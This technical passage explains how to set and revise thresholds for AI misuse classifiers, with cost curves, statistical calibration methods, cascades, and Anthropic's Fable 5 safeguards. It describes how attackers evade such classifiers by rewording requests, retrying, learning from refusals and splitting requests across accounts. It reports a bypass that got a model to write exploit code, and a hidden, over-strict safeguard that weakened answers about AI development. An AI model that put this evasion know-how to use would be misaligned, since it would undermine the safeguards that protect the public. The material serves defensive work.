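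The lower envelope shows what the classifier could achieve if the operator always knew π and reset the threshold to match. A fixed threshold gives a straight line that touches the envelope at only one point. The vertical gap between the line and the envelope is the regret, up to scaling. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) showed that an ROC curve can be transferred to this kind of graph by assuming a different rule for choosing the threshold, so the resulting curve depends on that rule as well as on the classifier.

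Provost and Fawcett work directly with the ROC curve's convex hull, the boundary formed by stretching a string over the top of all the available operating points. A point below the hull is not the best choice at any prevalence or error weight. Each combination of prevalence and error weight gives a slope β, so a range of prevalences corresponds to a segment of the hull. In the running example, slopes from 10 to 1,000 correspond to the segment with detection rates from 92% to 61%.

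The method is most useful when an operator has several classifiers. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, benign cases are five times as common as harmful ones, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range. For slopes between 0.5 and 3, each of three classifiers is best for part of the range.

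Suppose the operator in the running example also has a list of known attack phrases that catches half of harmful requests and flags 10 in every million benign ones. This filter is on the hull, and used alone it beats every threshold of the classifier if π is below about 1 in 130,000. Plausible values of π are all higher than this, so the uncertainty about π doesn't affect the choice between the filter and the classifier.

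Provost and Fawcett handle uncertainty by keeping every classifier on the hull and selecting one when the conditions become known. They call the result robust because it performs at least as well as the best available classifier under any conditions. That guarantee doesn't help an operator who must set a threshold while π is still unknown.

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models, measures performance in units of harmful requests caught. In the notation used here, the formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* is

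$$\text{net benefit} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} - (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} \times w$$

where w is the odds at the lowest probability of harm that would justify a flag. As that probability is 1/(k+1), w is 1/k, and the net benefit equals π − R/k. Maximising it therefore gives the same cut-off as minimising expected cost. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so the sign alone shows whether a threshold is worth using. At the cut-off of 2.96, the net benefit per million requests is −7 if π is 1 in 100,000, 70 if it is 1 in 10,000 and about 835 if it is 1 in 1,000.

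A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, so it varies k and holds the prevalence fixed. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, illustrates the method's purpose with two models that predict prostate cancer. One had a larger area under the ROC curve (0.67 compared with 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a doctor cannot tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions. When the prevalence is uncertain, the operator can draw one curve for each plausible value of π, or plot net benefit against π at a fixed k.

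Cárdenas and colleagues prefer to plot the detection rate against precision, the share of alarms that are real, with a separate curve for each prevalence. They argue that people can easily understand precision but can't easily judge whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. They also examined an "objective" measure that other researchers had proposed to avoid subjective judgments about how bad each kind of error is. Under this measure, the best threshold is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about whether an attack occurred. For a detector from a 1998 US military evaluation, with 6.5 attacks per 100,000 events, using this measure amounted to counting a miss as about 59 times as bad as a false alarm.

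In the running example, a cut-off of 2.96 catches 85% of harmful requests at any prevalence, but its precision is 0.6% at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, 5% at 1 in 10,000 and 36% at 1 in 1,000. A team that reviewed 300 flags would expect to find about 2, 16 or 107 harmful requests respectively. If the assumed error rates are right, the team can tell from the first few hundred flags roughly where in the range the prevalence lies.

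## Setting a threshold without assuming normal scores

When a classifier's scores don't follow normal curves, an operator can set the threshold by counting held-out scores or by fitting curves that allow for skew and heavy tails. Some of these methods still use the error weight k and the prevalence π. Others replace both with a limit on the false positive rate. That rate is easier to measure, but choosing a limit on it still implies a choice of error weight.

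### Minimising the error on held-out scores

The most direct method uses $n_0$ benign and $n_1$ harmful scores that played no part in training. For each possible cut-off, the operator computes

$$\hat R(c) = k\pi\,\frac{\text{harmful scores} \le c}{n_1} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{\text{benign scores} > c}{n_0}$$

and picks the cut-off with the lowest total. The method makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. The share of harmful examples in the held-out set doesn't matter, because the formula supplies π separately. The operator should still compare the lowest total with kπ, the cost of never flagging.

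The weakness is that few benign scores fall in the tail, so the estimated cost is noisy. With 1,000 benign and 400 harmful scores from the running example, one benign score above the cut-off adds as much to the total cost as 40 missed harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off from 3.15 to 2.84 raises the true cost by about 680 per million requests, but on average only 1.4 of the 1,000 benign scores lie between those two points. About 24% of the time none do, and the lower cut-off then looks better. With 10,000 benign scores, the lower cut-off looks better about 4% of the time.

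Kramár and colleagues set their Gemini thresholds this way, using a validation sample of 8,283 benign prompts and 483 attacks. With their weights, one missed attack in that sample counted as much as 1.7 false flags. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short test prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 58 of the benign validation prompts, enough to place a threshold fairly well, but at 0.1% it would flag only about 8. The test prompts were all about coding, unlike any of the validation prompts. This made the test more demanding, but it also means the chosen threshold was probably not the best one for the test traffic.

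The lowest error on the held-out data is also too optimistic as an estimate of future error, because the same data was used to select the best result. The Gemini team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. This usually helped a little, but for the linear probe with a running average, the selected run did slightly worse on the test data than the median run. To get an unbiased error estimate, an operator needs another set of scores that was not used to choose the classifier or the threshold.

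### Fixing the false positive rate

Neyman–Pearson classification maximises the detection rate while keeping the false positive rate at or below a limit α. If higher scores always mean a higher likelihood of harm, the best cut-off is the lowest one that meets this limit. The operator can find it from benign scores, without k, π or any harmful examples.

The cut-off therefore does not change with the mix of traffic. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two normal distributions whose means are 2 apart. A 5% limit on the false positive rate gives a cut-off of 1.65 whatever the mix. The cut-off that minimizes total errors is 1 when the two classes are equally common. When the positive class is twice as common as the negative one, that cut-off falls to 0.65 and its false positive rate rises from 16% to 26%.

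Setting the cut-off so that a share α of the benign sample scores above it, which is the obvious procedure, gives a true false-positive rate above α about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, drawn in equal proportions from N(0,1) and N(2,1), and set each cut-off so that at most 5% of the N(0,1) sample exceeded it. Only about half of the cut-offs had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. The procedure fails because a sample often contains too few high scores, which makes the cut-off too low.

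Their correction allows fewer flags in the sample than α suggests. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all benign requests exceed. Suppose the operator puts the cut-off at one of the benign scores, with m of the n scores above it. The cut-off is below t, and so breaks the limit, only if m or fewer scores in the sample exceed t. The chance of that is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

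The operator uses the largest m that keeps this chance at or below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 10,000 benign scores and a limit of 0.1%, the obvious procedure allows 10 flags and has a 58% chance of breaking the limit, while the corrected procedure allows 4 flags at a tolerance of 5%.

Even allowing no flags at all isn't safe if the sample is too small. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the minimum:

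$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, a false positive limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 benign scores, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. An operator with only the minimum number must set the cut-off at the highest benign score, which on average gives a false positive rate of a third of the limit. The table shows how much this caution lowers detection in the running example. The detection rates are typical values, since the cut-off varies from sample to sample.

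| Benign scores | Flags allowed for a 0.1% limit | Detection rate | Flags allowed for a 0.01% limit | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 73% | Too few scores | |
| 10,000 | 4 | 76% | Too few scores | |
| 30,000 | 20 | 79% | 0 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 80% | 4 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 81% | 83 | 59% |
| Distribution known exactly | | 82% | | 61% |

The 2018 paper also describes a version with no minimum sample size, meant for studies such as one of lung cancer in which the smaller group had 31 patients but a 5% limit required at least 59. This version assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same spread and calculates the tail from the fitted curve. For a misuse classifier, benign requests are rarely scarce enough to need this version, and using it would bring back the normality assumption the operator was trying to avoid.

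Harmful requests hidden in the benign sample are a more likely problem. Suppose the operator draws 100,000 requests from the running example's traffic and treats them all as benign. About 10 are harmful, and most of those score very high. With a limit of 0.01%, the procedure allows only 4 flags, so these few requests largely determine the cut-off. The cut-off rises from about 3.89 to 4.26, and the detection rate falls from 54% to 40%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled examples can make the standard procedure too conservative, and corrects this by using a lower-ranked score as the cut-off. Here, having a reviewer read the few highest-scoring requests and remove the harmful ones is probably simpler.

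The same mathematics can limit the miss rate instead. To keep misses below 10% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 29 harmful examples. In the running example, a 10% miss rate means a cut-off of 2.72 and a false positive rate of 0.33%. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends this to several classes ranked by importance. It sets the thresholds one after another, each limiting how often the classifier puts a case from a more important class into a less important one. An operator could use it to limit how often a request about weapons is treated as a minor violation. The guarantee would cover only attacks like those in the sample.

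### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns each score into a rank among known benign scores. For a new request with score s, the operator computes

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of benign calibration scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

and flags the request if p is at most α. The calculation relies on exchangeability, which means that a new benign request is as likely to take any place in the ranking as the calibration requests are. Its chance of landing in the top share α is then at most α, whatever the distribution of scores. Despite its name, this p-value is not the probability that the request is benign.

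The conformal guarantee is weaker than the Neyman–Pearson one because it limits the false positive rate averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, not the rate for the sample actually drawn. With 10,000 benign scores and a limit of 0.1%, the conformal cut-off has 9 calibration scores above it, and the true rate exceeds 0.1% about 46% of the time. However, the conformal method needs less data. A sample of 999 benign scores is enough for a 0.1% limit, and 9,999 are enough for 0.01%.

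In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 39,935 public emails. The harmful class included both phishing and ordinary spam. They calibrated the threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails for a target false positive rate of 1% and compared it with a threshold tuned on separate validation data. One scorer was BERT, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, older general-purpose models that they asked for a probability.

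| Scorer | Distinct scores | FPR, tuned threshold | Detection rate | FPR, conformal | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three scorers. The tuned rule's 4% for Claude is weaker evidence for the conformal method than it seems, because the tuned rule probably flagged a whole block of tied scores at its threshold. The validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that actually flagged at most 1% of them would almost never flag 4% of similar emails. Counting the validation emails flagged by the finished rule would have revealed the problem.

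GPT-4o produced only ten distinct scores, so no cut-off gave a false positive rate close to 1%, and Bista and colleagues would reject the model for this use. In a separate run with random variation in the answers, averaging three answers instead of taking one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false positive rate still near 0.5%. They also broke ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80%. But about 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get a different result on a second try.

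At 2% prevalence, conformal calibration reduced BERT's false flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. Both thresholds met the target. The conformal threshold produced fewer false flags because it was slightly stricter, and an operator could get the same reduction by raising the other threshold.

Bista and colleagues recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate examples for a 1% limit on the false positive rate. Lower limits need more. In their tests with BERT, calibrating on 100 examples gave an average false positive rate of 0.6%, with an equally large standard deviation.

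The p-values can also be used to choose among several actions. In the proposed scheme, a p-value above 0.10 clears an email automatically, lower values send it to an analyst, still lower values send it to a specialist, and values of 0.005 or below block it. Each boundary limits the share of legitimate email that gets the corresponding action or a harsher one.

Exchangeability fails when benign traffic changes. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions, roughly the share of traffic that has changed, the rate can be as high as α + ε. With α at 0.1%, a change in 1% of benign traffic could raise the rate to 1.1%. In the running example, if 1% of benign requests become hard negatives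 with a mean score of 2.5, a cut-off set to flag 0.1% of benign requests flags 0.38%. The Neyman–Pearson guarantee fails in the same way. Both guarantees also lapse when the developer updates the classifier or its prompt, so the operator must then score a new benign sample and recalibrate.

### Anthropic's fixed flag rate

In most of their Constitutional Classifiers++ experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This fixes the share of all conversations flagged, including harmful ones, which is close to the false positive rate if few of the WildChat conversations concern mass-casualty weapons.

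Fixing the rate lets researchers compare classifiers at roughly the same burden on users. The team paid people to attack each system and counted the attack strategies that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

| System | Share of production queries refused | Successful strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
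| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first two systems used the WildChat setting directly, and the cascade used it for its second stage. The paper gives no such target for the final system. The first three systems refused between a third and three-quarters as much production traffic as the 0.1% setting would suggest. WildChat is too large for sampling noise to explain this gap, so it probably comes mostly from differences between WildChat and production traffic. Users had fewer requests refused than expected here, but on a different service they could have had more.

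The attack results favour the later systems, but the counts are too small to rank the last three. At the cascade's success rate, 198,000 queries would produce between one and two successful strategies on average, and the final system had one.

### The error weight behind a fixed rate

There are good reasons to fix the false positive rate. The operator can measure it from benign traffic, whereas k and π may each be uncertain by a factor of ten. A company can also state this limit publicly, and outsiders with access to the scores can check it. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend the approach where people can't agree on how bad each kind of error is, or find it morally unacceptable to weigh one against the other.

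Choosing a false-positive rate still implies a weight for missed harmful requests relative to false positives. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% puts the cut-off at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is 78. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the implied weight, calculated as before, is about 130. The table compares this with what happens if the true weight stays at 100.

| Prevalence | Error weight implied by a 0.1% rate | Cost per million at that rate | Lowest possible cost |
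|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,300 | 1,180 | 490 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 130 | 2,810 | 2,790 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 19,100 | 12,700 |

If misuse becomes ten times more common, keeping the false positive rate fixed implies that each miss matters a tenth as much, which few operators would defend. The implied weight also changes when the classifier improves. If the separation rises from 4 to 5, a false positive rate of 0.1% implies a k of about 520 at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Keeping that rate uses all the improvement to catch more harmful requests, whereas the cut-off for a k of 100 would bother fewer users by reducing the rate to 0.03%.

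A suitable fixed rate can still do well. With π spread evenly on a log scale between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a rate of 0.1% gives an average cost of about 4,900 per million requests, only 3% more than with the cut-off based on the mean prevalence. But a rate of 1% gives about 11,000, and 0.01% gives about 8,500. Neither the Neyman–Pearson nor the conformal procedure provides a way to choose among these rates. An operator who prefers a fixed rate should therefore calculate the implied k at both ends of the plausible range for π, and change the rate if neither value is believable.

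### Dividing the work between two thresholds

A cascade can use one threshold to limit misses and another to limit false flags. Cunningham and colleagues did this in the two-stage system they built before their final one. They set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that this stage, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

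For the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on, the final system combines the logits (log-odds) from the two stages:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses if z exceeds the final threshold, which happened for 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges passed on. The first threshold mainly determines the computing cost and the second the burden on users. A harmful exchange has to cross both, so the overall detection rate is

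$$D = D_1 \times D_{2\mid 1}$$

where $D_{2\mid 1}$ is the detection rate among harmful exchanges that passed the first stage. If the first stage catches 98% and the second catches 85% of those, the system catches 83%. No setting of the second threshold can recover what the first stage missed.

In Anthropic's final system an exchange always gets a second opinion before a refusal, but in the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a very high probe score is enough for a flag. The language model sees only the prompts between the probe's two thresholds. To place the thresholds, the team started from a policy of sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide some prompts, working inwards from both ends of the score range. Letting it pass the m lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

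$$L(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\ell_{\text{pass}}^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\right)$$

where the two terms are the weighted errors on prompt i if the probe passes it and if the language model decides. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts. At each step the method takes the saving in language-model calls that adds the least error, from whichever end offers it. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

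With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cost advantage is clear, but the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may be partly due to chance.

### Fitting skewed and heavy-tailed curves

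An operator who has reasonable estimates of k and π, but too few scores to rely on counting, can replace the normal curves with more flexible ones. de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, use the skew-normal distribution, whose density is

$$f(s) = \frac{2}{\omega}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{s-\xi}{\omega}\right)\Phi\!\left(a\,\frac{s-\xi}{\omega}\right)$$

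where φ is the standard normal density, ξ sets the location, ω the spread and a the skew. When a is zero this is the ordinary normal curve. A related family, the skew-t, has a fourth parameter that makes the tails heavier. The operator fits a curve to each class separately and finds numerically where the likelihood ratio equals β. There is no closed form.

As with normal curves of unequal spread, that equation can have several solutions, or none. The paper proves that it has exactly one solution, which minimises the expected loss, if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score and passes from below β to above it. This condition holds for normal curves with equal spreads, but it can fail when the two classes differ in spread, skew or tail weight. Operators should therefore check how many times the derivative of the expected loss changes sign.

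In antibody data from an earlier Covid-19 study, de Paula and colleagues found that a skew-t fitted the uninfected group best for all four antibodies, and a skew-normal fitted the infected group. With this pair of curves, the likelihood ratio can't be increasing everywhere, although they describe it as strictly increasing. The upper tail of a skew-t shrinks far more slowly than that of a skew-normal, so the ratio falls towards zero at high enough scores. This caused no visible problems at the values of β they used, which ran from 1 to 27.

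The assumption of normal scores matters more when harm is rare. Suppose benign scores in the running example follow the heavy-tailed t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom used earlier, while harmful scores stay normal. The likelihood ratio then peaks at about 400, near a score of 5. At a β of 100, the best cut-off is 3.53. At a β of 1,000, which corresponds to a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio never reaches β, so it is best to flag nothing. The binormal formula instead gives a cut-off of 3.73, with a predicted detection rate of 61%.

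In simulations with 200 to 1,000 scores, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true cut-off about 94% to 95% of the time. These conditions were mild, because the simulated scores came from the same families that the method fitted and β was never above 1.33. For one antibody, with β at 27, the method reduced the estimated cost by 63% compared with Youden's cut-off. But calling everyone uninfected would also have had a lower estimated cost than Youden's cut-off (0.100 compared with 0.132), and the method's reduction against that alternative is 51%. Both reductions were calculated from the fitted curves, not from new patients. The method also assumes that the prevalence is known.

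### Modelling only the tail

Extreme-value theory avoids relying on the middle of the benign distribution by using only the highest scores. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 showed that, for most common distributions, the part above a high enough point u has approximately the same form, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > c) \approx p_u\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(c-u)}{\tau}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

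Here $p_u$ is the share of benign scores above u, τ is a scale, and γ describes how heavy the tail is. When γ is zero, the formula becomes $p_u e^{-(c-u)/\tau}$, an exponential tail. The operator chooses u, perhaps so that 1% of benign scores lie above it, and fits τ and γ to those scores. The fitted curve gives the false positive rate at any higher cut-off. Its slope gives the benign density $f_0$ for the likelihood ratio, so the operator can still use k and π.

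Even the exponential version does well in the running example. The table compares it with a normal curve fitted to all the benign scores, with enough data assumed to rule out sampling error.

| Benign scores | Cut-off | True FPR | Normal curve | Exponential tail above the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.15 | 0.081% | 0.081% | 0.088% |
| Normal | 4.30 | 0.0008% | 0.0008% | 0.003% |
| Heavier tails | 3.15 | 0.48% | 0.081% | 0.52% |
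| Heavier tails | 4.30 | 0.13% | 0.0008% | 0.13% |

For the heavy-tailed scores and a β of 100, the exponential tail gives an optimal cut-off of 3.59, close to the true optimum of 3.53. Raising the cut-off from 3.15 to 3.59 lowers the cost by about 8%.

Sampling error limits the benefit. With 10,000 normal benign scores, 100 lie above u, and the estimated rate at 3.15 has a relative standard error of about 26%, compared with 35% from counting the flags. Estimating γ as well would remove some or all of that gain. The method is more useful at cut-offs beyond nearly all the observed scores, where counting gives no estimate, but the answer there depends heavily on γ. The method also assumes a smooth tail, which isn't true if there is a cluster of hard negatives above u or many tied scores at the top of the scale. No tail model can predict a cluster that isn't in the sample.

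### Matching the method to the data

| What the operator has | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that look normal in the tail, with estimates of k and π | Binormal formula | A small departure from normality multiplies the false flags |
| About 100,000 benign scores, several hundred varied harmful ones, k and π | Minimise the weighted error on held-out scores | Noise if few benign scores lie near the cut-off |
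| At least 3,000 benign scores for a 0.1% limit, or 30,000 for 0.01%, and a limit that must hold | Neyman–Pearson with the order-statistic correction | The limit implies an error weight that nobody chose |
| At least 1,000 benign scores for a 0.1% limit, and a limit that need only hold on average | Conformal calibration | The true rate exceeds the limit in nearly half of samples |
| A few hundred scores per class with smooth, skewed distributions, plus k and π | Skew-normal or skew-t curves | Several solutions or none when β is large |
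| Many benign scores, but almost none above the likely cut-off | Extreme-value tail model | Hidden clusters of hard negatives |
| A cheap classifier and an expensive one | Two thresholds, one for each stage | The first stage's misses are permanent |
| Only ten or so distinct scores | None until the scores are finer | No cut-off near the desired rate |

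## Revising the threshold after deployment

All of these methods set the threshold from past traffic, so it goes out of date when the traffic, the attackers or the harm they can do changes. Each change affects a different term of the cut-off formula, so an operator who updates only the prevalence can move the threshold in the wrong direction.

### What changes and where it enters the formula

The formula for equal spreads depends on the prevalence π, the error weight k, the benign and harmful means μ₀ and μ₁, and the spread σ.

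The prevalence π rises when a group starts a campaign or a new model can do something that attackers want. It falls when refusals and bans deter people. The error weight k rises with the model's abilities and falls when other freely available tools gain similar abilities. The mean score of harmful requests, μ₁, falls as people reword requests that the classifier blocked.

Scores for benign requests can shift when the company adds a product or accepts longer inputs, even if users type the same things. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its Fable models check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results.

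The table shows what happens to the running example if the operator leaves the cut-off at 3.15 after one such change.

| Change | Term | New best cut-off | Cost per million at 3.15 | Cost per million at new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign raises prevalence to 1 in 1,000 | π | 2.58 | 20,600 | 12,700 |
| Other tools catch up and k falls to 10 | k | 3.73 | 1,010 | 490 |
| Attackers reword and the harmful mean falls to 3 | μ₁ | 3.04 | 6,410 | 6,340 |
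| A new product raises the benign mean to 0.5 | μ₀ | 3.57 | 6,000 | 4,410 |

Resetting the threshold helps a lot in every row except the third, where attackers disguise their requests. In that case the loss more than doubles, and resetting the threshold recovers only about 1% of it, so the operator needs a better classifier.

Deterrence complicates the first row because π can depend on the threshold. If strict flagging reduces prevalence to 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a higher cut-off of 3.73, and adopting it could bring the attackers back. The operator should use the prevalence expected at the new cut-off rather than the prevalence measured at the old one.

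### Why correcting the prevalence is not enough

The standard corrections for a change in prevalence assume that harmful requests still score as they did before. Suppose the mean score of harmful requests falls from 4 to 3 while the true prevalence stays at 1 in 10,000. At a cut-off of 3.15, the classifier now catches 44% of harmful requests instead of 80%. An operator who still assumes 80% detection would estimate the prevalence at 0.55 in 10,000, even with a perfectly measured false positive rate. With that estimate, the formula raises the cut-off to 3.30, although the optimal cut-off has fallen to 3.04.

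Repeating the correction makes the mistake worse. If the mean score of harmful requests falls to 2, the best cut-off is 3.30, which catches 10 harmful requests in 100. The first update instead moves the cut-off to 3.62, which catches only 5. The next estimate of prevalence is even lower, and after several rounds the cut-off settles near 3.87, which catches 3.

Two changes can also hide each other. If the number of harmful requests doubles while their mean score falls to 3, the classifier catches 88 per million requests instead of 80, so misuse would seem to have risen by only a tenth.

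### Repeated attempts

A person whose request is blocked can try again. If each attempt has the same miss rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

$$1-(1-\text{FNR})^n$$

With a miss rate of 20%, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over five tries.

Repeated attempts lower the best cut-off, though by less than one might expect. Suppose the running example has 100 attackers for every million benign requests, each tries five times, and one success does all the harm. Catching one attempt then helps only if the classifier also catches the other four. Flagging pays where

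$$\frac{f_1(c)}{f_0(c)} > \frac{1}{k\pi\,n\,(1-\text{FNR})^{n-1}}$$

with π as the number of attackers per benign request. The best cut-off is 2.89 instead of 3.15, and the chance that an attacker succeeds falls only from 67% to 51%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that resubmitting a refused request produces another refusal because the refused content is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes routing that sends the rest of such a conversation to the weaker model for about an hour, since the first model would predictably decline again. The chance of success stays at 20% if all five attempts are identical, and is about 48% if the scores of one attacker's requests have a correlation of 0.5.

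Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the operator too optimistic, because people learn from refusals. If every refusal lowered the attacker's next score by half a standard deviation on average, at least one of five tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The operator therefore has to measure success over a series of attempts by testers who can adapt.

The operator is better protected when an attack needs several answers. At a 20% miss rate, someone who needs five independent answers and cannot retry gets all of them 0.03% of the time.

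### Evidence from the whole account

An account's history can justify a different threshold from the one that suits a single request. If scores are independent within each group, the odds that an account is harmful are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_i \frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}$$

When the operator knows only that a score exceeded the cut-off, the likelihood ratio for that request is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is harmful and sends only harmful requests. In the running example, if the classifier flags an account's first request, the account has a 9% chance of being harmful. If it flags the second request too, the chance rises to 99%.

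That jump depends on benign users being flagged at random, but the same people tend to be flagged repeatedly. Suppose 1% of benign accounts belong to security researchers whose requests have a mean score of 2.5. The chance that an account is harmful is then 2.3% after one flag and only 9% after two, because nearly all benign accounts with two flags belong to researchers. Banning every account with two flags would therefore mostly ban researchers.

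The operator can still replace π with the probability that a request from the particular account is harmful. If the operator estimates this at 1% from the account's history, the best cut-off for the next request is 2.00. If the operator has verified the customer and estimates it at 1 in a million, the cut-off is 4.30. A request that scores 3 would be flagged on the first account but not the second. Similarly, Anthropic verifies security professionals and offers them several access tiers, though every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

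Account-level evidence has to adjust for the number of requests a user sends. At the running example's false positive rate, a benign user who sends 1,000 requests has a 56% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse by a heavy user. A flag may also come from a file or web page that the user didn't write. Attackers can split their requests among many accounts, as the distillation campaigns did.

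### How Anthropic revised Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Bricken and colleagues explained on launch day that requests on all biology and cybersecurity topics would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, so that the public could use the model's other abilities sooner. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It later explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

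The launch setting implies a high k. A more capable model gives an attacker more help, which makes a miss more harmful, while an answer from Opus 4.8 harms a benign user less than a refusal. The launch post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. If the running example's classifier scored sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones, the implied k would be about 41,000. This figure is only an illustration, because Anthropic made the classifier flag more partly through its rules about which topics to flag.

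Users complained at once. Interconnects found the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. It objected mainly to a separate safeguard that, without telling users, weakened answers about building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that critics, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, complained that this restriction would slow AI development.

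Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it argued that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It still called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a flag slows the drift in harmful scores because attackers don't learn what triggered it. But benign users also can't tell that the answer is unreliable, which lowers k by making each false flag worse.

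Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next revision, which followed a bypass in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged benign coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% applies to one technique, so it doesn't give the miss rate for other attacks.

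The new classifier was better at detecting one kind of request but raised more false flags elsewhere. Whether that was a good trade depends on k, and Anthropic's tests suggest k was low for this behaviour. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, so a miss gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the episode had taken Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, so another such miss would probably have hurt the company much more than the public.

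Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses explicitly compares the model with other tools, using the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. A threshold based on the 2021 value of k would now be far too strict for that request.

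The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by improving the classifier. If the new version still caught as many harmful requests, the precision of its flags rose almost sevenfold. Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research but did not publish a miss rate. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Biology requests now fell back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which probably reduced the harm from a false flag.

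Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the model was now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. That part of the drop comes from a new definition of harmful use, which lowers π even if people make the same requests, and it isn't evidence of how well the classifier works. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is misleading to the extent that those blocks were intended under the old rules.

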